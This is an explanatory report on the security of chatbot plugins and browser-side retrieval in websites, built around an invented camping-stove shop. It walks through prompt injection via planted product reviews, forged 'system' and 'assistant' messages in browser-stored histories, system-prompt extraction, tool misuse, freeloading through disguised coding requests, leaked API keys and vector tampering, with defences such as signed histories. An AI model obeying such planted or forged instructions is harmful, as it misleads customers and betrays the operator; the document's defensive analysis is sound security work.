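# Security of language-model features in web products: browser-side retrieval, customer chatbots and the integrity of what they show

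## How a language-model feature is built into a website

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece (a token) at a time. Companies put these models into their websites as support chatbots, page assistants and search boxes that reply in sentences. Most rent the model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and ordinary web software carries text between the site and the provider. The operator is the company or person whose site has the feature. A visitor is anyone who uses the feature through the site, including an attacker.

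The software between the user and the model determines what text reaches the model and what happens to the reply. A flaw in that software can undo safeguards the provider trained into the model, so it is useful to trace a single request from start to finish.

### One question, from browser to answer

Larkfield, an invented online shop that sells camping stoves, has a chat window in the corner of every page. Ana, a logged-in customer, types, "Will the Tern stove run on the gas canister I ordered last month?"

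A script on the page sends her message to the server in an HTTP request, the standard way browsers communicate with servers. HTTP doesn't link one request to the next, so something has to store the earlier turns of the conversation. Larkfield's server or the model provider can store them, or the browser can keep them and resend them all with each new question. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins, third-party products that add a chatbot to a site and pass messages to a commercial model. Eight relied on the browser to store the earlier turns, which lets a visitor alter them.

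The server then assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, Larkfield's standing instructions: answer only questions about our products and orders, be polite, and so on. *IHDec* (2026) writes the input for turn *T* of a conversation as

$$P_T = [S;\ H;\ U_T;\ D_T]$$

where *S* is the system prompt, *H* the earlier questions and answers, *U_T* the new question and *D_T* the documents that the server has looked up. The semicolons mean only that the server joins these texts end to end.

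Retrieval supplies the documents. Before Ana arrives, a crawler copies the text of Larkfield's pages, and other software cuts it into overlapping chunks, which together form the knowledge base. A second model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When Ana sends her question, the server converts it in the same way and picks the chunks whose lists are closest to it. Kaya and colleagues built a replica with 35 product pages from a company that sells water bottles, using chunks of 600 tokens that overlapped by 300. Some plugins skip the search and copy an entire source, or the page the visitor has open, into the input. A few train the model further on the site's text.

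The crawlers that Kaya and colleagues tried mostly stripped out the HTML and kept all the visible text. On Larkfield's page for the Tern stove, staff wrote the description, and anyone with an account can write a review underneath. Such a crawler turns the description and reviews into one run of plain text.

The product page gives the type of canister the stove takes, but only Larkfield's order system has a record of what Ana bought. The model needs a tool, a function it can call, to get that record. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, training material from a web-security company, describes the usual sequence. The server sends the model the question and a description of each function. The model returns structured text containing the arguments for the order lookup. The server runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation as a new message and calls the model again, and the model then writes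 the answer. Only the server executes anything, and it does so with its own permissions. PortSwigger points out that a user like Ana may not know the call took place.

Some tools, such as order lookups, only read data, while others make changes. One plugin introduced tools in February 2025, and Kaya and colleagues had found 144 chatbots using them by April. Of these, 42 had functions that the site's own developers had written, and leaked metadata suggested that such functions covered order lookups, database access and password recovery.

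The reply comes back as text, often in Markdown, a simple notation for bold type, links and images. The script in Ana's browser converts it to HTML and displays it. Ana reads that the Tern does take screw-top canisters and that hers is one.

### Who calls the model, and on how many sites

Larkfield can set this up in two ways. In the first, its own server holds an API key, the secret that identifies a paying account at the model provider, and calls the provider directly. Chatbot plugins for WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, work this way. In the second, Ana's browser sends her message to a plugin company's servers, which add the system prompt and the retrieved passages and call the provider on Larkfield's behalf. Larkfield pays the plugin company a subscription and configures the chatbot in a dashboard.

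The second arrangement breaks less often. When Kaya and colleagues spot-checked 200 sites in September 2024, they found 37 with a visible chatbot that did not work, and 30 of those called the provider from their own server. The most common cause was that the site had run out of OpenAI credit. But an intermediary makes it harder to see what text reaches the model. With the WordPress plugins, the researchers could use their own key to read the exact text in OpenAI's logs. With almost all the others, they had to infer it by questioning the chatbot. A shop trying to reconstruct an incident would be in the same position.

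The best figures on how many sites use these plugins also come from Kaya and colleagues. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for snippets of HTML that identify each of the 17 plugins. The August 2024 archive, which covers 38.3 million registered domains, had 10,417 such sites. The April 2025 archive had 17,474, a rise of 68 percent in eight months. Of these, 5,266 used a WordPress plugin and 12,208 went through a plugin company. Two of the plugins, which account for 1,182 sites in April 2025, have no figure for August 2024; without them the rise is about 56 percent.

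These counts include some chatbots that don't work and miss some that do. A chatbot's HTML can be present on a page even if the chatbot is broken, and only 125 of the 200 spot-checked sites had one that answered. The researchers also left out larger customer-service platforms such as Zendesk, Tidio and Intercom, and their method cannot detect a feature that a company wrote for itself. The figure of 17,474 therefore covers only one part of the market, mostly small organisations, though the researchers also found local governments, universities and international airports in it.

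Newer counts measure other things. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025) gives more than 100,000 active installations for a single WordPress plugin. Many of those sites presumably have no public chatbot, since the plugin's directory page, *AI Engine*, also advertises an assistant for writing and editing posts. Spivak's *Proposal* (May 2026) asked W3Techs, which tracks the technologies that websites use, to create a category for chat and AI widgets because it had none. Spivak mentions that another tracker, BuiltWith, follows tens of thousands of live sites in this area, but that category includes chat windows staffed by people. Researchers still use the old count. For example, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026) cites Kaya and colleagues for "more than 10,000 websites".

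### Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

The server labels each message with a role, which gives the model some indication of where the text came from. The role is *system* for the operator's instructions, *user* for Ana's question, *assistant* for the model's earlier replies and *tool* for the results of function calls. Retrieved passages also belong under *tool*, although many plugins put them elsewhere.

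Message roles differ between providers. OpenAI has added a *developer* role, one step below *system*, for the company that builds the product. Anthropic's interface puts tool results in a marked block inside a user message. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) maps the interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google onto one scale, with tool text at the bottom, user text above it, and system and developer text at the top.

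A label has no effect unless the model has learned to act on it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. It proposed training models to follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's current order as system, developer, user, tool, and state the rule exactly. Start with the set of all possible replies, *B*₀. Go down the roles in order, and let *C_i* be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*. Then

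$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if any reply lies in both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Larkfield's prompt limits the model to replies about Larkfield's products and orders. If Ana asks for her answer in Portuguese, the model should comply, because it can do so within that limit. It should disregard another visitor's request for a Python program, since no reply could fulfill that request and stay within the limit.

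The rule only settles conflicts. Suppose a review of the Tern stove contains an instruction to say that Larkfield handles refunds by telephone and to give a fraudster's number. Larkfield's prompt doesn't mention telephone numbers, and an answer can include the number while staying on the subject of products and orders, so on a literal reading the rule allows the model to follow the instruction. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a stricter standard, under which a model should use tool text as information and never obey instructions in it.

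Training of this kind helps a good deal. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept generating new conflicting messages, then had human testers attack it, adapting their attacks as they went. The model followed the higher-ranking instruction in 88.2 percent of cases, up from 63.8 percent before the training, but it still failed more than one time in ten.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

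Web developers have faced a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with a parameterised query, which reserves a slot for the customer's input, and the database engine never executes what is in the slot. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns developers against the comparison. He argues that a language model has no such slot, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, and developers can only try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on top of that.

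Ye and colleagues looked inside the models for the distinction between roles. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect on that activity. They then tested it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85 percent as reasoning with the correct labels, 83 percent with no labels, and 85 percent with the whole conversation labelled as user text. The score therefore depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on its label.

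In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifier showed the least confusion about roles to 70 percent where it showed the most. The model may therefore give a review on Larkfield's site the same authority as a customer's request if it reads like one, however the server labels it.

A further difficulty would remain even with better labels. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that no message is inherently an instruction or data. A review might say "ask support to swap the valve before first use". That is useful information if Ana wants to know what other buyers advise, but it works as a command if the chatbot can open support tickets and opens one in response.

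Researchers disagree about how far training can close the gap. Ye and colleagues think that current defences mostly rely on memorised attacks, which would leave models vulnerable to new wordings. Guo and colleagues have some evidence against this, since their model also improved on kinds of attack that were not in its training. David C expects that nobody will ever eliminate the problem the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection, and advises operators to plan for the attacks that get through. Assuming that some attacks will succeed seems sensible for a shop, given a failure rate above ten percent after dedicated training.

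Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect if it arrives in content the model reads, such as a review, an email or a web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind; most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. It showed that the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page on screen, followed instructions on that page that a human reader could not see. On Larkfield's site, an attacker can inject instructions by posting a single review of a stove, without opening the chat window. Once the review is in the knowledge base, it can affect every customer who asks about that stove.

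The two kinds can overlap. Greshake and colleagues also describe attackers who trick customers into pasting hostile instructions into a chat.

### What the browser protects

Browsers separate sites by origin, which is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a page's address. Under the same-origin policy, a script on one origin cannot normally read data from another, so a malicious site in another tab cannot read Ana's order history. A script takes the origin of the page it runs in, regardless of where it was loaded from. If Larkfield includes a plugin company's script directly in its pages, that script can do whatever Larkfield's own scripts can. If the plugin company instead serves the chat window from its own domain in an iframe, a page within the page, the policy keeps the chat window and Larkfield's page apart.

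Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that lets an attacker's script get around this boundary and run in another person's browser as if it belonged to the site. The script can then read everything that the site's own scripts can. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that maintains widely used lists of software risks, includes chatbots as a route for XSS because a page may treat part of a model's reply as code.

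A Content Security Policy (CSP) limits the damage. The site sends this header with each page to tell the browser where it may load scripts, images and other resources from. OWASP recommends a strict CSP for pages that display model output. The policy checks where resources come from, not what the text means, so it can block a script from an unknown server but not a false telephone number in a sentence.

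None of these boundaries extends to the model's input, where only role labels separate the operator's instructions, Ana's question and a stranger's review.

### Who attacks whom, and what they can damage

A visitor can attack the operator. They may try to obtain the system prompt, use a model that Larkfield pays for, or trigger a tool call with arguments they choose. PortSwigger compares this to older attacks in which someone uses a server to reach a system they cannot reach directly. In Larkfield's case, a visitor could use the chatbot's connection to reach the order database.

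In the false refund number example, a third party attacks a visitor. The customer and the shop are both honest, and neither sees the instruction that produced the answer. Kaya and colleagues found that most of the affected plugins did not record the retrieved passages in the operator's dashboard, so Larkfield would have trouble finding the review afterwards.

Third parties can also reach the operator's staff, who read chat logs and increasingly use AI tools to manage the site. Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* lists a flaw from 30 September 2026, CVE-2026-96561, that allowed this indirectly. Someone without an account could get text into the website's error log, which the plugin's AI "Advisor" then processed. The entry classes the flaw as stored cross-site scripting, meaning the planted text could run as a script, presumably in an administrator's browser.

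*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* deals with assistants that the site's own operator has set up to manipulate customers. Protecting the system from intruders does nothing about this serious problem, because the system is working as the operator intended.

Greshake and colleagues sort the possible harms into six groups, including fraud, malware and loss of service. For a feature like Larkfield's, a more useful division is between leaked data, unauthorised actions and untrustworthy answers, because each needs different controls. Data leaks when the wrong person receives information from the model's input or from a source its tools can reach. This can happen by accident. Kaya and colleagues found chatbots that gave out email addresses and details of past customer-service conversations. The surest protection is to keep such data out of the model's reach. An unauthorised action, such as resetting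 the password on someone else's account, can happen only if the code behind the tool allows it, and that code can check who is asking regardless of the model's output.

Untrustworthy answers are harder to define. An answer has output integrity if the operator's sources support it and it contains nothing that an attacker planted. The fraudster's telephone number violates output integrity, and so does a mistake, such as the chatbot telling Ana that the Tern takes a canister it does not take. No permission check in the shop's software would catch that mistake.

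## Conversation history and credentials kept in the browser

Suppose Ana follows her question about the canister with "and how long will it last?" The model can answer only if its input contains the earlier exchange, because the model providers' interfaces, like HTTP, carry nothing over from one request to the next. OpenAI describes its text-generation requests as independent and stateless. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* also says that developers can write the earlier answers themselves, and the provider accepts these as readily as real ones. Whoever assembles the list of messages has to make sure it is genuine.

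Three of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined use WebSocket, a connection that stays open throughout the chat, so the server can store the conversation with that connection. The other 14 use ordinary HTTP requests. Six of these store the conversation on a server, either their own or the model provider's. The remaining eight keep it in the browser, so the plugin maker doesn't need a database for it, but none of them checks whether the history the browser sends back has been changed.

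### What a visitor can forge

Anyone can open a browser's developer tools, copy a request, edit it and send it again. In the eight affected plugins, the request contains a list of messages, each with a role and text. The server adds the system prompt and passes the list to the model.

A visitor can therefore rewrite an earlier answer. If the chatbot refused to discuss anything except stoves, the visitor can replace the refusal with an agreement, and the model then continues as if it had already agreed. The visitor can also add a message with the role *system*, which the model receives as a further instruction from Larkfield, alongside the real system prompt and with the same rank. Seven of the eight plugins accepted both forged answers and forged system messages, and the eighth accepted only forged answers.

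About 8,000 sites used these plugins in August 2024. A forged history affects only the conversation it arrives in, so it doesn't show false answers to other customers. It makes the chatbot easier for the forger to manipulate, such as by getting it to reveal its instructions, do tasks for free or misuse a tool.

Kaya and colleagues tried the first of these on 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin. When they simply asked for the system prompt, 1 percent of the chatbots revealed it. They then forged a message in which the chatbot was under maintenance and had to show its instructions to developers. The forged message worked on 56 percent of sites when it had the *system* role and 55 percent when it had the *assistant* role. At least one version succeeded on 219 sites, or 73 percent.

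The jump from 1 to 56 percent exaggerates the effect of the role, because the forged request had a cover story and the plain one did not. The researchers had no copies of the real prompts, so they counted a success when an answer contained at least three sentences that read like a system prompt, which a model could in principle have made up. Most of the answers were probably real, though, since 76 percent of the prompts closely matched a template published by the plugin maker or another source, and 31 percent were exact copies.

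An attacker who reads a chatbot's prompt learns which rules to get around, even if the prompt was copied from a public template and is hardly secret. About 97 percent of the prompts included an instruction to refuse questions outside the chatbot's subject.

### The laboratory test

To separate the role from the wording, Kaya and colleagues built their own chatbot, a sales agent for the water-bottle company whose pages they had copied. They tested 11 models: five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google, the newest of them from 2025. They ran each model with three system prompts based on those from the live sites. The basic prompt described the job and set few limits. The strict prompt prohibited tasks unrelated to the job, and the third also explicitly prohibited programming.

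The attacking instructions arrived as a system message, an assistant message or part of an ordinary user message. The user version represents a visitor to a site whose plugin blocks forgery. Each combination ran ten times, for three goals:

- to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt;
- to make it write a short Python program;
- to misuse a tool that posts notifications to the company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. The tool's instructions allowed one channel and two topics, and the attacker tried to post a link to a channel that the whole company reads.

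The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded, averaged over the models.

| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the prompt | Basic | 54% | 41% | 28% |
| | Strict | 60% | 38% | 0% |
| | Strict, no programming | 60% | 42% | 1% |
| Write a program | Basic | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| | Strict | 62% | 38% | 0% |
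| | Strict, no programming | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Misuse the tool | Basic | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| | Strict | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| | Strict, no programming | 60% | 71% | 37% |

The system column covers only OpenAI's five models because, at the time, the other two providers accepted only one system prompt. Ten runs per model in each setting is also a small sample, so zero successes is compatible with a true rate of about one in four, though the averages are more reliable.

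For the first two goals, under either strict prompt, the same instructions almost never worked when sent in the user role but often worked when sent in a forged one. Kaya and colleagues report that, across their experiments, forging the role made instructions three to eight times as effective.

A stricter prompt helped against the programming attacks but did not prevent misuse of the notification tool. It stopped the programming attacks sent in the user role and reduced the success rate of those using forged system messages from 98 to 24 percent. The strict prompts limit the chatbot to its job, but sending notifications is part of that job. The attacker changes only where the notification goes and what it contains, which are set in a separate block of tool instructions that the plugin attaches to the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues conclude that hardening one set of instructions does little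 to protect the other.

In the forged columns, tool misuse rose as the prompt got stricter. The increase from 30 to 60 percent in the system column comes from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which went from almost never failing to failing every time, while GPT-4.1-mini improved. Because the models moved in different directions, the increase probably doesn't mean that strict prompts are harmful.

The results also differed widely between providers, which the averages don't show. All three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku misused the tool in every run from the user role, and these four models account for nearly all of the 37 percent in the last column. OpenAI's models hardly ever misused the tool without a forged message. Preventing forgery would therefore have done little to protect an operator using a Gemini model of that generation, at least against this attack.

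Kaya and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the tool instructions. It added general rules, such as ignoring any message that tries to change how the tool works, and specific ones, such as using only the listed channel and topics. Attack success fell by 40 to 75 percent. That is a large drop for a few sentences of instructions, but an attack that had worked 60 percent of the time would still work 15 to 36 percent of the time. The conference reviewers pointed out that nobody had tested the new instructions against an attacker who adapts to them. Larkfield can do better by having its server refuse any channel except the permitted one, whatever the model requests.

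### Why one label matters so much

Models learn the instruction hierarchy from training examples in which a user message tries to override a system message and the model refuses. A forger changes one token of the input, from *user* to *system*, so the same text carries a label that always meant "the operator" in training. Kaya and colleagues call this a distribution shift, because the input is unlike any the model was trained to refuse. The model may therefore fail to refuse it.

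A model that obeys a forged system message is arguably following the hierarchy correctly, because the hierarchy puts system messages first and the model has no way to check who wrote them. The plugin let a stranger send messages labelled as the operator's, and more training on conflicts between users and operators wouldn't fix that.

The attack's rise from 0 to 60 percent when the label changed is compatible with the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge the source of a text mostly by its style. Ye and colleagues measured how a model represents text internally, while Kaya and colleagues measured whether it obeyed, which probably depends on both label and style. Ye and colleagues also imitated the model's own reasoning inside an ordinary user message, with no forged label, and got several recent models to answer requests they normally refuse. Blocking forged roles therefore removes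 one advantage but still lets attackers use imitation.

### What has changed with the models of 2026

Forgery has become more dangerous since Claude models began accepting system messages among the other turns of a conversation. In the laboratory test, they couldn't receive a forged system message because Anthropic's interface had only one place for system instructions, outside the conversation. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* confirms that this was the rule until recently. LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests between model providers, dates the change to 28 May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 became the first Claude model to accept such messages.

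According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a later system message now takes precedence over earlier ones and the original system prompt. A forged one would therefore override Larkfield's own instructions. The interface returns an error if the message is in the wrong place, for example if it doesn't follow a user message or certain tool results. That stops careless forgeries, but a visitor who controls the whole message list can put the forged message where the rules allow. Anthropic warns developers never to put outside text in a system message, because the model will treat it as the operator's, and a plugin that forwards whatever list the browser sends violates that warning.

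Published tests on newer models mostly measure how they handle ordinary conflicts between instructions rather than attacks. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting but harmless instructions, such as different naming styles for the fields in a file, and varied where each one appeared and under what role. In most conflicts, every Qwen model followed a later message over an operator's instruction at the start of the conversation. Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, followed the operator only 6 percent of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the operator. Because the instructions were harmless, these results don't predict how often an attack succeeds. They suggest that a visitor to a chatbot built on Qwen might not need to forge anything, because the model often follows a later user message anyway.

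Qwen 3.5 does have one structural advantage. The template that prepares its input rejects a system message anywhere but at the start.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) also found a gap between protecting the prompt and protecting the tools. It tested conflicts between system and user messages separately from conflicts between users and tool results, and strong results on the first did not guarantee comparable results on the second. The attack differs from the one on the Slack tool, where the instructions came through the conversation, but in both cases an operator could wrongly read a good score for obeying the system prompt as a score for safe tool use.

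### Keeping the history on a server

The simplest fix is for Larkfield's server, or the plugin company's, to keep the conversation, so that the visitor has no history to edit. The browser sends only the new question and a random session identifier, and the server labels the question *user* whatever the request contains. But the operator then has to store customers' conversations, decide when to delete them and make sure nobody can guess another customer's identifier.

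It would be only a partial fix for the server to keep accepting the browser's history but discard any message labelled *system*. This takes one line of code, but it would give little protection, because forged assistant messages worked almost as often as forged system messages on the 300 live sites, and a visitor could still send those.

The model provider can hold the conversation instead. Kaya and colleagues suggested Threads, a feature of OpenAI's Assistants interface, but that interface closed on 26 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*. OpenAI now offers Conversations in its place. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* describes a second option, in which each request identifies the previous response and the provider links them. With OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, developers must still manage the history themselves.

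Anthropic's *Release notes* record that a similar feature, message threads, was added in beta on 2 November 2026. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so a customer who goes to look for a canister in the garage may return to find the thread gone. Larkfield would then need its own copy of the conversation to continue, and if that copy is in the browser, the original problem returns. Storing the conversation with the provider also gives no protection if the plugin lets the browser add messages with any role to it.

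### Signing each message

Operators who want to leave the history in the browser can sign it. Kaya and colleagues recommend signatures made with a secret that stays on the server. One standard way to build them is HMAC, a calculation that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short tag. Anyone with the key can recompute the tag, and anyone without it has no practical way to produce the right tag for a changed text. For message number *t*, the server computes

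$$\text{tag}_t = \mathrm{HMAC}(k,\ \text{session},\ t,\ \text{role}_t,\ \text{text}_t,\ \text{tag}_{t-1})$$

where *k* is the secret key and tag₀ is a fixed starting value. The server sends each message to the browser with its tag. When the history returns, the server recomputes every tag in order and rejects the request if any of them differs.

In an example conversation, Ana asks about the Tern (message 1) and the chatbot replies that it can't give discounts (message 2). If she changes the reply to promise her half price, the tag the server recomputes no longer matches the one she sent back. Each of the other inputs to the tag prevents a different attack.

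| Ingredient | What a visitor could do without it |
|---|---|
| Secret key | Compute valid tags for any invented message |
| Session | Bring in a genuine answer from another conversation |
| Turn number | Move or repeat a genuine message within the conversation |
| Role | Resend their own signed question as a system message |
| Text | Rewrite an earlier question or answer |
| Previous tag | Delete a message, or combine pieces from two versions of the conversation |

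The role is easy to overlook when calculating the tag. The server signs everything Ana types, so if the calculation left out the role, she could type a new rule for the chatbot, receive a valid tag for it, and send it back labelled *system*.

The previous tag links the messages into a chain, which already fixes most of their order, so the turn number is partly a second safeguard. The previous tag also stops Ana from swapping replies between two versions of a conversation. She could send two different third messages after the same opening and receive a different fourth message in reply to each. Both replies have the same session and turn number, but each is valid only after the third message that produced it.

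The server also has to mark clearly where one field ends and the next begins, for instance by putting each field's length in front of it. If it joins the fields without marking the boundaries, session 12 at turn 3 and session 1 at turn 23 both begin with "123".

Even a correct chain doesn't stop Ana from removing the last few messages and continuing from an earlier point, because every remaining tag is still valid. She could use this to retry a question until the model answers, with none of its earlier refusals in the input. To prevent this, the server has to store the latest tag for each session. A tag takes much less space than a conversation, but if they have to store data for each session anyway, many operators may prefer to keep the whole history.

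Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested a check of this kind, which compares a fingerprint of the stored history with the one saved at the previous turn. It caught all 126 alterations for each model and raised no false alarms. The mathematics almost guarantees that result, so the test mainly confirms that the software worked. A more useful finding is that filters that search for suspicious wording flagged 35 to 50 percent of innocent sessions in the same experiments. The added delay is also small. In measurements the paper cites from earlier systems, fingerprint checks took 2 to 4 percent extra time, and the median delay for signed changes was under five milliseconds.

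A valid tag proves only that the server handled the message. Giovanny and colleagues stress that a system can store and sign a false statement. If Ana types an attack as an ordinary question, or the chatbot gives a wrong answer, the server signs that message too. Order records or retrieved passages in the signed history also remain readable in the browser unless the server encrypts them.

Anthropic already runs a chained check for a different purpose. Its recent models return their reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the developer sends back on the next turn. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, each block depends on the system prompt, the tool list and every earlier message. If any of these changes, the interface either returns an error or discards the block. On Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic made the error the default for accounts created from 31 August 2026. But a plugin can't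 rely on this check to detect forged histories, because developers can choose to have failing blocks discarded and a forged history may have no reasoning blocks to check.

### What the plugin makers did

Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to all eight makers in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its server and introduced stricter prompts. The maker of the second most popular, a WordPress plugin, replied that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". It changed the plugin to log a warning when it detects a forged message, but left the messages editable. When the paper appeared in November 2025, the researchers knew of no fixes by the other six makers.

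A site may have good reason to edit a conversation, such as to add a note about the current page to a customer's question or correct an answer before the conversation continues. But if a script in the browser makes the change, the server can't reliably distinguish it from a visitor's forgery. Larkfield could instead make such edits on the server and sign the result, or let the browser choose from a short list of approved changes that the server then applies.

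By the researchers' counts for individual plugins, the eight plugins were on about 13,300 sites in April 2025. Of these sites, 7,600 used the repaired plugin. The other roughly 5,700 had a plugin that still accepted forged histories, though some of their chatbots will have been out of order.

### Keys in the page and free computing

Worse, one of the eight plugins called OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the site's API key in the page's traffic for anyone to copy. More than 130 sites used the plugin in August 2024. A thief could use the key to send requests from anywhere, without the chatbot's system prompt, until the credit ran out. Kaya and colleagues notified the plugin's maker twice, but it only partly fixed the leak. An operator whose key has been exposed should revoke it, because copies still work after the key is removed from the page. The replacement should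 be kept on a server that calls the model on the browser's behalf.

Even if the key is hidden, people can use the model at the operator's expense through the chat window. *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*, Brejlová's article for the Czech site Lupa.cz, describes a demonstration in Prague by Chema Alonso, a security researcher at Cloudflare. He asked the chatbot of an online comics shop for help with programming, and it refused. He then made the program part of a request for help choosing a comic, and the chatbot wrote it in COBOL. Alonso also showed how someone could wrap such a chatbot in an interface and offer it to other people. Through the interface, he requested a biscuit recipe, a short science-fiction story and more code, and the shop paid for each answer.

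The zeros in the laboratory table may understate how often such requests succeed. In those tests, a strict prompt stopped every request for code from the user role, but the researchers used fixed attack texts selected in advance. Alonso adjusted his request after a refusal, as a real freeloader would. Brejlová reports his view that the trick works fairly often, depending on the model and the phrasing, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

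Larkfield can limit the loss without recognising every disguised request. Its server can cap the length of answers, the number of questions per visitor and the total spending per day, regardless of what visitors write. However, once a freeloader has used up the daily spending cap, the chat stops working for Ana as well.

### A debug page and millions of profiles

The most serious leak in this group did not involve tricking the model. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe a large company's publicly accessible AI assistant, which they reviewed for SRLabs, a security consultancy. They don't name the company.

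A script on the assistant's page contained the address of the server behind it, which is normal because the browser needs that address to send requests. But the developers had left the server's web framework, Django, in debug mode, which displays detailed error reports for programmers. Without logging in, the researchers sent one malformed request and received a report that listed the server's internal addresses, the system prompt, and the administrator's username and password. The password was also weak enough to guess.

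Rehme and colleagues used it to open the administration panel, which did not require a second proof of identity. There they could read every conversation and uploaded file, and change the assistant's instructions. The panel also displayed users' access tokens, the strings that prove to another service that someone has logged in. The tokens came from the company's Microsoft identity system and were still valid. One of them allowed its holder to read the profile of every user in the organisation, which had millions of accounts. The researchers confirmed this with one sample request and reported the problem, and the company fixed it.

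They sell such reviews, and one case doesn't show how common the problem is, but their explanation is plausible. Companies launch assistants quickly and concentrate on the model, while the server around it accumulates passwords and tokens for every system the assistant has to reach. Each weakness in this case had an ordinary fix. Turning off debug mode would have kept the password private, and a second login factor would have made it much less useful. A token limited to its owner's profile would have exposed only that employee.

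## Retrieval that runs in the visitor's browser

Some operators move retrieval from the server to the visitor's browser to cut server costs, answer faster or keep the visitor's own documents off the network. But the visitor or a hostile script on the page can edit passages held in the browser as easily as they can edit a conversation stored there.

This kind of retrieval takes three forms, which a site can combine:

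- a search index, which the site sends to the browser or a script builds there from the visitor's files;
- a page reader, a widget that copies text from the page on screen and sends it to the model;
- a browser-supplied model, such as the one behind Chrome's Prompt API, which can write the answer on the visitor's own computer.

### Searching an index in the browser

*MeMemo* (Wang and Chau, 2024) introduced the first open-source JavaScript toolkit for searching passages by meaning inside a browser. As on a server, the search compares passages by their vectors, the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces from them. In the paper's example, a developer computes these vectors in advance with a small model that produces 384 numbers per passage. The browser then runs the same model on the visitor's question and looks for the passages with the most similar vectors.

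A common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert p \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the question's vector *q* and the passage's vector *p* and adds the results. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

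Suppose Larkfield's index holds three passages with two numbers each, and Ana's question, "Which canister does the Tern take?", has the vector (4, 3).

| Passage | Stored vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| The Tern takes screw-top canisters. | (3, 4) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| The Heron takes pierceable cartridges. | (0, 5) | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| Delivery takes three working days. | (−3, 4) | 0/25 = 0.00 |

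The browser retrieves the Tern passage. If someone changes the Heron's vector to (4, 3), its score rises to 25/25 = 1.00 and the browser retrieves the Heron passage instead. The model might detect that this passage describes a different stove, but it no longer has the Tern passage to answer from. The text of Larkfield's passage is unchanged, so a check that compared only the text with the original would not detect the change.

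With three passages, the browser can compare the question with each one. For large collections, MeMemo uses an approximate method called HNSW, which links each vector to its neighbours in a graph with several layers. The search starts in the sparse top layer, keeps moving to whichever neighbour is closest to the question, and drops to a denser layer when it can get no closer. It checks only a small part of the collection, so it may occasionally miss the best match.

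Memory is the main constraint. Wang and Chau point out that some browsers limit a tab to 256 MB, which holds about 83,000 vectors of 384 numbers. MeMemo therefore keeps only the graph in memory and puts the vectors in IndexedDB, a database built into browsers that can use up to 80 percent of the disk. The limit would hardly affect Larkfield, since a thousand passages need about 3 MB at the same eight bytes per number.

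In *WebANNS*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) found that MeMemo slowed down badly on large collections, so they built a faster engine. They ran 100 searches on each of seven combinations of computer and browser. The table gives the range of 99th-percentile times, the time within which 99 of 100 searches finished.

| Collection | MeMemo | WebANNS |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 paper abstracts (4 MB) | 4–16 ms | 1.5–4 ms |
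| About 13,000 financial documents (214 MB) | 20–67 ms | 8–22 ms |
| 120,000 paper abstracts (460 MB) | 45–171 ms | 14–32 ms |
| 60,000 Wikipedia passages (901 MB) | 3.0–16.9 s | 13–43 ms |
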